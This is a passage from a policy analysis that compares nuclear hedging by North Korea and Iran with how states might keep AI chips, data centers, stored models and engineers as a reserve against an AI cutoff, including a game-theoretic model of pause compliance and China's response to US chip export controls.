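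In the late 1990s North Korea obtained centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Pakistan's president later put the number at nearly two dozen. By the summer of 2002 American intelligence agencies believed North Korea was buying parts for a full-sized enrichment plant. The freeze did not mention enrichment, but North Korea had promised in the Agreed Framework to take steps to implement its 1991 declaration with South Korea. History News Network notes that the declaration prohibited enrichment.

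American diplomats confronted North Korea in October 2002 and reported that it had admitted to the program, which North Korea later denied. *Did North Korea Cheat?* (Harrison, 2005) recounts that the Bush administration then declared it was no longer bound by the deal, and that the United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments on November 14. North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, restarted the small reactor the next month and reprocessed the stored fuel rods that year. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

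That weapon used plutonium from the plant and fuel rods that the deal had let North Korea keep, not uranium from the secret enrichment program that had led to the cutoff. The United States had punished a uranium violation by ending an agreement that was still limiting plutonium production, much as the Carnegie Endowment had feared in the dispute over missiles. It could have imposed a smaller penalty aimed at the enrichment program, though it is unclear whether North Korea would then have given up its centrifuges.

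The two larger reactors deteriorated during the eight-year freeze, and North Korea never finished them. A recipient's ability to restart its program can therefore decline considerably even if nobody makes it dismantle anything.

### Was the enrichment insurance?

Lawrence, in *International Security*, describes two camps. One sees the secret program as proof that North Korea was buying time and had always planned to cheat. The other accepts that North Korea cheated but says the United States did too, by failing to deliver on time what it had promised. President George W. Bush rejected that charge in March 2003, in a statement reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*: "The United States honored its side of the agreement. North Korea didn't."

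The timing fits both views. North Korea was acquiring centrifuges well before the reactors' 2003 deadline, which suggests it never intended to depend on the deal. But the CIA estimated in November 2002 that the centrifuge program had begun in earnest only about two years earlier, when the reactors were already far behind schedule.

North Korea's choice of enrichment as insurance counts against the more sympathetic reading. A government worried about late oil shipments could have stored fuel or repaired its coal mines. A small enrichment plant would not relieve power cuts, and North Korea had no power reactor that needed enriched fuel. Enrichment would, however, replace the bomb material that the freeze had stopped North Korea from making. If North Korea was insuring itself, it was probably doing so against American hostility.

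That possibility may also help explain why the deal promised nuclear reactors at all. Lawrence notes that fossil-fuel power stations would have solved North Korea's energy problem much better, and that neither camp explains the choice. One answer is that North Korea's leaders wanted a large, slow project that would commit the United States and its allies to a relationship for decades. If so, they would have learned something from each delay about American intentions as well as about their electricity supply.

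The best evidence for the insurance reading is that North Korea kept its plutonium plants frozen for eight years. In that time, the plants could have produced far more bomb material than a few dozen centrifuges could. A government that only wanted weapons quickly would have had little reason to accept the freeze, though one that wanted oil first and weapons later might have accepted it.

People also disagree about how far the enrichment program had got. Harrison argues that the Bush administration distorted its evidence, and in 2007 an American intelligence official told Congress that the agencies had only moderate confidence that a production-scale program existed. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The American Prospect (2010) reported that many analysts had not expected the program to be so advanced.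 The hall makes it hard to argue that North Korea had never been serious about enrichment, but a plant installed years after the deal ended is weak evidence of what existed in 2002.

One would expect a small secret program from either motive, and North Korea's leaders may have had both. *The Domestic Politics of Implementation* (Aoki 2018) considers how American politics affected the implementation of this agreement and a later one. But even if Washington had delivered everything on time, a hidden program would have endangered the deal because American officials could not tell how large it was. They had to either ignore a program that might have been large enough to make bombs or punish North Korea for one that might have been small.

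### Iran's argument for domestic enrichment

Iranian officials say their country needs its own enrichment because foreign suppliers have been unreliable in the past. Their usual example is Eurodif, a company that France founded in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to build an enrichment plant in southern France. Sweden soon left, and Iran took over its 10% share through a joint company with France. Iran owned 40% of the joint company, which owned 25% of Eurodif. The Shah's government lent $1 billion toward the plant and gained the right to buy a tenth of its output.

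Iran never received any of the uranium. After the 1979 revolution, the new government canceled much of the nuclear program and stopped its payments to Eurodif. When it later asked for its uranium, France refused, arguing that the contract had lapsed. After a long, bitter dispute, the two countries settled in 1991. France repaid the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in all, and Iran kept its shares in Eurodif but gave up its claim to the uranium.

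Eurodif illustrates how little protection foreign ownership gives in a political dispute. Iran owned part of a working plant but could not get fuel out of France without the French government's consent. A recipient of AI benefits that bought a share of a data center on its provider's territory would have the same problem. Eurodif is a poor example of a supplier abandoning a customer that kept its side of a contract, because Iran itself had stopped paying.

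Iran has a stronger case in the Tehran research reactor, which makes medical isotopes. The United States had supplied the reactor, but after the revolution it withheld fuel that Iran had already paid for. Argentina provided replacement fuel in the early 1990s, which was running out by 2009. Under a proposed swap, Iran would have sent most of its low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for finished fuel, but the two sides could not agree on who would deliver first. Iran began enriching to 20% in February 2010 and later made the fuel itself.

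But fuel security does not explain why Iran hid so much. Iran disclosed its enrichment plant at Natanz only after an opposition group exposed it in 2002. It told the IAEA about a second plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow, in 2009, when Western governments already knew about it. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated program of work relevant to nuclear weapons until the end of 2003. Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, also uses Russian fuel.

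### What the 2015 deal allowed Iran to keep

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It kept its enrichment industry but accepted tight limits on it. "Breakout time" in the table is the estimated time to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and doesn't include the additional time needed to build the bomb.

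| | Before the deal | Under the deal | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | More than 20,000, most of them faster models |
| Highest enrichment level | 20%, until January 2014 | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes | Nearly 10 tonnes |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least a year | Probably under a week |

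Under the Iranian deal, the centrifuge limits were to last ten years, and the limits on enrichment level and stockpile were to last fifteen. Iran put most of its surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring, since the deal did not require it to destroy them, and it could continue some research on faster models. Iran therefore had restart capacity that inspectors could count.

The enrichment program Iran was permitted to keep was almost useless as a fallback source of reactor fuel. Enrichment is measured in separative work units (SWU). A power reactor the size of Bushehr needs roughly 100,000 SWU a year, and the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could provide perhaps 4,500, or less than 5% of that. But enriching enough natural uranium for a bomb takes only about 5,000 SWU, so negotiators could describe Iran as about a year from a bomb with the same machines. Like Japan's plutonium, this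 capacity was much better suited to making weapons than to replacing imported fuel.

In return, Iran regained access to oil markets, banks and tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad. Its crude exports roughly doubled within about a year of the sanctions relief taking effect in January 2016. The other parties also prepared for Iranian cheating through a procedure known as "snapback". Any of them could complain to the UN Security Council of serious non-performance, and the old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

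Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States, but the deal's text recorded Iran's position that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran could therefore threaten to use its centrifuges if the United States defaulted.

### From the American withdrawal to the 2025 strikes

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits, so this was an arbitrary cutoff. Trump objected that the deal let Iran keep enriching uranium, that its limits would expire, and that it did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups abroad.

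All the other parties stayed in the deal, but this did Iran little good. The United States threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European companies valued their American business more. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million in 2019. European governments set up a payment channel, but it completed only one transaction, for medical supplies. An agreement with several providers therefore offers little protection if one of them controls something that the others' companies cannot do without.

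Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began exceeding them in steps. In July 2019 it passed the stockpile and enrichment limits, and in November it resumed enriching at Fordow. Iranian officials said they would reverse these steps if the sanctions relief returned. In January 2021, soon after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran resumed 20% enrichment. In February it cut back inspections, and in April, after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60%. No Iranian power reactor uses uranium enriched to 60%, and reaching that level takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%.

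The steps gave Iran something to trade but did not restore the deal. Talks with the Biden administration came close in 2022 but failed. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, although American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet again that weekend, and the United States soon joined in.

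Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause in August 2025, weeks before it was due to expire, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran had clearly broken the deal's limits by then, so this counts as a punitive cutoff. But Iran had started breaking them in response to an arbitrary cutoff. It argued, with Russian and Chinese support, that the Europeans had lost the right to use the clause because they had failed to deliver the promised benefits. The deal had no procedure for judging whether a provider of benefits had defaulted.

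### Iran in late 2026

The 2025 strikes stopped Iran's enrichment, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), but they also left the rest of the world knowing much less about what Iran still had. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the IAEA can only estimate that more than 200 kg of its most highly enriched uranium remains at one of them. The day before the bombing began, Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

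The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, starting a second war. In June, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), American officials described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran would again receive a benefit that Washington could withdraw. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reported that, according to Iran's state news agency, the country would insist on its right to enrich and to keep its enriched material.

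Iran and the United States had not reached a lasting settlement by early December, and PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described a war with no end in sight. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In October Vice President JD Vance called for a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, leaving it unclear whether Washington still demanded an end to all enrichment. Iran's security chief repeated in November that the country's enriched uranium would not go abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

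### Hidden and permitted hedges

Letting Iran keep some enrichment as a hedge probably made its nuclear deal possible. Between 2003 and 2005, Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, then rejected their offer in August 2005 because it required a lasting halt. Iran had at most a few hundred centrifuges in those years. It had about 19,000 by 2013, when the United States accepted that a final agreement could include some enrichment. Talks stalled in 2025 when the United States again demanded zero enrichment. The attempts to get a stricter deal gave Iran years to expand its enrichment program, though more pressure might eventually have won one.

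The frozen plutonium plants played a similar part in North Korea. The country would hardly have dismantled them in 1994 in exchange for reactors due nine years later. The secret centrifuges could not have made the deal more acceptable to the United States. They may have made North Korea's leaders more willing to leave the plutonium plants idle, but this would have helped the deal only as long as the centrifuges stayed secret.

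It is harder to say whether either hedge caused the collapse. North Korea's enrichment was the immediate reason for the cutoff, but senior Bush administration officials already wanted to end the deal. John Bolton, then at the State Department, later wrote that the intelligence on enrichment was the "hammer" he had been looking for to shatter it. Without the secret program, opponents would have had a much weaker case, but the deal might still have failed because of delays to the reactors.

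Iran's enrichment was within the deal's limits in 2018, but Trump still cited it as a reason to leave. Even if a provider has formally accepted a hedge, the hedge can weaken support for the deal in the provider's country, especially if opponents can point to a date when the limits end. Giving up enrichment would not necessarily have kept the US in the deal, since Trump had other objections, and without centrifuges Iran would have had less ability to threaten a response.

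Both hedges survived the cutoff, but neither replaced what the recipient had lost. Iran's centrifuges could not pay for its imports. Oil sales to China, which recovered strongly after 2020, did far more to reduce the effect of the sanctions. The centrifuges gave Iran bargaining power, but to use it, Iran had to move steadily closer to a bomb, which increased the risk of attack.

Before the United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, governments could check Iran's reserve against agreed numbers, so they could disagree about its intentions without also disagreeing about how many centrifuges it had. In 2002 the United States had no such figures for North Korea's enrichment. But a permitted reserve can be checked this way only while the recipient admits inspectors, and both Iran and North Korea restricted or expelled them after losing the benefits.

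North Korea went on to build dozens of nuclear weapons and has not been attacked, while Iran stopped short of building one and has been bombed in two successive years. Other governments may conclude that stopping just short of a weapon is the most dangerous choice. The comparison exaggerates the value of the bomb, because North Korea could already devastate Seoul with artillery and has China as an ally. Even so, a government that has lost its benefits and kept a reserve has reason to draw that conclusion.

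## What a state must keep to recover from an AI cutoff

Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage under the 2015 deal and was enriching uranium at Fordow again four years later. A reserve of AI capability would not keep as well. Chips fail or fall behind newer designs, engineers lose touch with current methods, and a stored model stays as it was on the day of the cutoff. The table gives rough judgments about each part of the reserve.

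| Part | What it restores | How fast it loses value | Remaining need for foreign suppliers | Mainly gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The ability to run models, or to train them if there are enough chips | Within years | Replacements, repairs, software updates | Both |
| Powered data centers | Somewhere to run the chips | Slowly | Electrical and cooling equipment | Both |
| Stored models | Services at the level of the stored model | As fast as newer models improve | None for the copy itself | Fallback |
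| Engineers with recent training experience | Development of new models | Probably within a few years | Little, although engineers can emigrate | Restart |
| Training data and software | Development of new models | Slowly | The chip maker's own software | Restart |
| Chip production | New chips | Slowly, once a factory exists | Machines and materials from a few companies | Both |

### Chips and data centers

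Estimates of how quickly AI chips fail vary. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running language models on 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 design that now costs about $60. The cluster had eight hardware failures, a rate of 6.25%. SpaceDaily reported that a Meta study of its Llama model found a rate of 9% a year. At 9%, a reserve of 1,000 chips would shrink to about 690 in four years.

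Losing the manufacturer's repair service could make this much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had monthly hardware failure rates of 2–5%, and that many failures needed vendor repair. If a cutoff ended all repairs and those rates continued, only 54–78% of the machines would still work after a year.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average chip life of 2.8 years before a failure, based on records from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 graphics chips from 2012 to 2019. But Goedecke points out in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the chips in the coolest part of Titan's cabinets survived for three years. A state that wants its reserve to last should probably spend generously on cooling.

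An aging cluster loses the capacity to restart frontier training sooner than the capacity to run a fallback model, because chips often drop out of frontier training while they can still serve users. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, examined five chip designs from the V100 onward. The median time between a design's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Chips can serve users for longer than that. The head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which came out in 2020.

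A government can recover some of the cost of its reserve by renting out chips it does not need, but the income is hard to predict. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, noted that the hourly rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 to around $2.50, and took this as a sign of weak demand for older chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* later found that customers were renewing H100 contracts at their original rates, some through 2028.

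Data centers take a long time to replace. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the time from project approval to running chips at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Individual projects vary greatly, and the UAE figure excludes delays from the war with Iran. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a state with an empty but powered building has already done the slowest part of the work. But during a chip embargo, it would have few chips to install there.

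### Stored and open-weight models

Storing a model is the cheapest part of a reserve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable disk.

The best of these models are now a few months behind the leading proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

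The gap is wider on some tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay in the skills needed to hack and defend computers. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look better than they are.

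For most public services, relying on AI models a few months behind the newest would be a minor nuisance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models take about 4.4 months to match closed ones on the length of task they can complete, and that both can handle work that would take a person less than eight hours. Cyber defense is a harder case, because an attacker might have a newer model.

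These gaps stay small only while developers keep publishing new models, which depends on a few companies and their governments. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban in mid-2026 and decided against it. If publication stopped while frontier development continued, a model four months behind on the day of the cutoff would be 16 months behind a year later. But if an agreement had halted frontier development everywhere, the stored model would hardly fall further behind. A recipient's fallback therefore stays useful longer if the provider is also limiting its own development.

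A state cannot train a model's successor from the model's weights alone. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of a national model, so a complete training recipe exists, though not for a frontier system.

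### Engineers, data and chip factories

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Barnett thinks that such a small pool would make it hard for a government to recruit leading researchers into a secret program unnoticed. A recipient that keeps a few hundred of these researchers has a valuable reserve that its provider can probably see.

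There is little evidence on how quickly these researchers would lose their skills, but their knowledge could go out of date fast. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, someone using three-year-old methods would need 27 times as much compute as someone using current ones. If an agreement stopped research everywhere, old methods would stay current for much longer. Training smaller models, where permitted, could also keep engineers in practice.

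Data and software are easy to copy, and a stored collection of text remains useful for years. But programs for Nvidia's chips generally rely on Nvidia's own platform, CUDA. Installed versions of CUDA should keep working after a cutoff, though without security fixes or support for new kinds of model.

Almost no recipient could make its own replacement chips. Barnett notes that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that they depend on a handful of suppliers for advanced memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Most states' chip reserves would therefore shrink until someone agreed to sell them more.

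*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes among its open questions how long a state would need to produce its own chips, build an AI data center or reach a particular capability. Estimates of how long a recipient would take to catch up should therefore have wide margins of error.

### One cluster for two purposes

A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, according to Barnett, but only a few to run. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, just enough for one copy of a one-terabyte model and some working space. A thousand H100s could run about 60 copies, which might be enough for the essential public services of a small country.

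The same thousand H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' training limit in about three weeks, using $1.4 million of chip time at $2.50 an hour. Repeating a frontier run would be much harder. *GATE* puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take those chips just over three years, even if none failed. At the same hourly rate, the chip time would cost about $70 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The largest runs now surely cost more.

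Better algorithms would shorten that time. After two years of threefold annual improvement, the same chips could reach the capability of that 2025 run in about four months.

A cluster's size is a better guide to its restart capacity than the type of chip in it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt data center as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. A government doesn't need a larger cluster than that to keep its hospitals and tax offices running, although it might want one for its companies.

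### Gan's model of a pause

A state's catch-up time also depends on what happens to everyone's chips during a pause in development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both promise to stop improving their AI. Capability runs from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). At full speed, the leader would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

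The follower starts six months behind and improves in two ways:

follower's speed = its own research + δ × (the capability gap).

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. In the calibrated model, δ is 10.6% a month, and diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

If the leader halts and the follower does not, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows and must rely more on its own research. At the same capability and date, that research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's, so the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the follower's own research had a constant speed a and the initial gap were G, the catch-up time would be ln(1 + δG/a)/δ. When diffusion starts out about four times as fast as the follower's own research, this is twice the original lead.

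If both sides pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both continue to install chips. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year. In the model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after one year of compliance catches up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.74 months. The catch-up time does not halve each year because extra chips do not speed up diffusion.

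The catch-up time is also the time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but 1.0 if the other discovers it in time and the race resumes. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%, even though a cheater would still succeed about 68% of the time at that threshold.

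If monitoring produces discoveries at random at an average rate of m a month, a 32% chance of discovery within w months requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, w must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the countries would no longer both agree to enough monitoring, even though nobody has cheated.

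Many of these numbers are assumptions. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month path from 0 to 1 come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the rate of diffusion to fit them. He also assumed compute growth, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and writes that the values he gives to survival and to strategic control are not based on evidence. The model calculates the 8.61 months, the 5.74 months and the date of 18.9 months from these inputs.

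That date is very sensitive to the model's assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. A one-month delay in responding to a discovery brings the date forward to month 14.8. The general conclusion that growing compute shortens the warning time is much more robust, holding throughout the model as long as the follower's research capacity grows.

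Gan models two rivals, not a provider and a recipient. The only punishment in his model is a return to the race, so the model omits the benefits that a recipient would lose in a cutoff. Most recipients would also be much further behind than his follower and have far fewer chips.

His paper includes a formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, which can be applied to a weaker state. A hypothetical recipient two years behind the leader, with 1% of its compute, would need about 37 months to catch up if the leader halted. After a two-year pause in which the recipient's compute kept doubling every six months, it would need 18 months. If the agreement froze its chip stock at the start, it would need nearly 11 years, no matter when it started catching up. Diffusion would shorten all three times.

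A limit on the recipient's chips can therefore keep its catch-up time from shrinking only if research limits also hold, because better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips. Knowledge diffusion also matters. For Gan's original follower, halving it raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it only to 13.3.

### Chips compared with plutonium

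The main isotope in Japan's plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the stock will remain a potential source of weapons for as long as anyone needs to plan. A chip reserve may be largely obsolete for frontier training within five years, so a provider that stops selling chips can wait for that to happen, which a supplier of nuclear fuel cannot do with a plutonium stock.

Chips have far more everyday uses than plutonium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with current chips can earn nearly $200 million a month, while Japan struggles to find reactors for its plutonium. Owning chips is therefore weaker evidence that a state wants to hedge than owning plutonium is, and giving them up costs more. A government that misuses its chips for a few weeks loses only the rent for those weeks.

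Large AI clusters are hard to hide. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips by December 2025 and drew more than 200 megawatts. But outsiders could easily miss a cluster of a thousand H100s, which needs only 1 to 1.5 megawatts with cooling, about as much as a big office building. Even a cluster that small is much bulkier than 8 kg of plutonium metal, which takes up less than half a liter.

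Counting also works better for plutonium than for chips. If a government takes plutonium for a bomb, inspectors can find that some is missing. But chips that are training a forbidden model stay in their racks, and their serial numbers still match the register, so inspectors must find out what the chips are computing, which is much more intrusive.

The forbidden threshold is also clearer for plutonium. The amount needed for a bomb depends on physics and weapon design, and the IAEA has used the same 8 kg figure for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would have to fall below two within two years to give the same protection.

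### What a treaty would let members keep

Scher and colleagues' draft would let members keep their AI chips and continue to run existing models, under strict conditions:

- Within 120 days, members move every cluster with more than the speed or memory of 16 H100s into declared facilities. They update the register of these chips every 90 days.
- Members give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the coalition's technical body must approve the move.
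- Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Members may not salvage parts without permission.
- American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Members may train existing models further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP.

Much of this is compatible with fallback capacity. A government could adapt an open-weight model to its own language and laws within the 10^23 FLOP limit, which 16 H100s would take about five months to reach. But the ban on salvaging parts could hurt a recipient that had lost access to the manufacturer, which would want to use parts from broken machines to repair others. The approval rule would also let the technical body, over which the United States and China each have a veto, block replacement chips from a friendlier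 country.

The 16-chip limit is low enough that old, cheap hardware could exceed it. The 128 old V100s in *DumpsterCluster* have about the same combined peak speed as 16 H100s, and their memory would put them over the limit. At $60 each, they would cost less than $8,000, compared with about $500,000 for the H100s in 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to track second-hand hardware that most companies no longer want.

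The research limits would reduce restart capacity more. The draft bans work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would make violations harder to detect, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, running whistleblower programs and gathering intelligence. Engineers could still run models and do approved training, but a recipient could not legally keep a team working on better frontier methods.

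Scher and colleagues propose moving chips into a few known places so that they are easier to watch and, if a member breaks the agreement, easier to disable. Being easy to disable is a drawback for a recipient that fears an arbitrary cutoff, because a hostile government would know where to find its reserve of chips. Scher and colleagues also consider scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI, and no recipient would have a fallback.

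Withdrawal rules affect how much a state needs to keep in advance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving such an agreement, based on data center construction times. The fastest plan at gigawatt scale is 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier project took about four. Four months' notice might suit a leading AI power. But if a provider withdrew and ended its benefits on the same schedule, a recipient that built at Germany's typical pace would need about ten times that long to open a new data center. Four months would be enough to download models and reassign chips, but only if the chips were already in the country.

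### Allowing inference while blocking training

Running a model takes only a few chips per copy, and the copies do not have to communicate. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over fast connections. A government could therefore divide its reserve into groups of about 16 chips with slow links between them, and a hospital using the system would hardly notice.

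Slow links would make forbidden training harder but not impossible. Barnett identifies distributed training, which spreads the work over many small clusters, as one of the main ways to evade limits on large ones. Possible responses include stricter limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters and searching for suspicious internet traffic, though a capable government might be able to disguise it.

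Inspectors would also need to tell inference from training inside declared facilities. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because much of its computation is inference. The model runs inference to attempt a task many times, and the developer then adjusts it to favor the successful attempts. Barnett warns that if rival states did not trust the monitoring, they might demand to see everything the chips ran or insist on switching them off. Switching them off would cause the loss of service that the reserve was supposed to prevent.

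The distinction matters much less once an existing model is dangerous. A model that could automate AI research might improve algorithms quickly without a large training run. Some models also become more capable when they can run longer on a problem. Barnett argues that governments would then have to monitor even small clusters. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no state could prove to the others that it had destroyed every copy.

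In 2025, Scher and colleagues could treat the models of the time as safe enough to leave running. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, and Mozilla estimates that they can do tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed models can. An agreement negotiated in 2027 would probably need to limit training and also list the models that members may run. Inspectors would check that each cluster was running an approved model. A recipient could keep a reserve for translation, paperwork and medical advice, but the best open-weight model might not be on the list.

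## What governments did after the United States restricted AI chips and models

In 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling an AI chip to China, then reversed the decision. In June 2026 a US order led to the worldwide shutdown of two of the most capable AI models for nearly three weeks. These episodes are the closest evidence so far of how states react to an AI cutoff. Unlike states in the proposed bargain, however, the governments that lost access had not promised to limit their own AI development, so no commitment stopped them from building as many data centers as they liked. Under an agreement, some of them might have hedged less or hidden their hedging.

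### Nvidia's chips in China

In 2022 the United States began limiting which advanced AI chips companies could sell to China, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of one of these chips, the H20, by telling Nvidia that it needed a license to sell it. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

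Beijing then began to discourage purchases and had effectively halted H20 sales by around August, according to TradingPedia (2026). In September, Chinese regulators told the country's largest technology companies not to buy any of Nvidia's AI chips. The ban covered the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the latest American limits. Several Chinese companies had already started testing that chip, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025).

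In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the administration reasoned that withholding American chips would only hand the Chinese market to Huawei. The formal terms, issued in January, required each chip to pass through American territory for inspection and incur a 25% duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*.

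China did not take up the offer. Chinese customs held up the H200 in January, and officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special cases, such as research with universities. In late February an American official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* later reported that the licenses were in place but no chips had arrived, and that Nvidia's forecast for the quarter assumed no revenue from China. It is unclear whether China has admitted many H200s since then.

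### Why Beijing turned the chips down

Beijing had withheld permission for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and the usual explanation is that it was protecting its own chipmakers. *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* (Liu) gives this reason and reports that the government later planned to let some of the biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to ease a shortage. A Reuters report carried by LexisNexis also describes the government as trying to balance demand for advanced chips against the growth of the domestic industry.

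Beijing's refusal of the H200 makes more sense as long-term insurance than as a response to fear of another cutoff alone. The chips keep working after sales stop, so a government that expected a new ban could have bought as many as possible beforehand. Chinese chipmakers need customers in order to improve, but each Chinese AI company would rather have the better American chip, so Beijing took the choice away from the companies. Clayton and colleagues described the same conflict between individual firms and a domestic supplier.

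But China might have followed the same policy even if the United States had never cut anything off. It had been trying to make more of its own chips for at least a decade, for commercial and military reasons. The American reversals probably strengthened that policy and made it easier to defend to companies that wanted Nvidia's chips.

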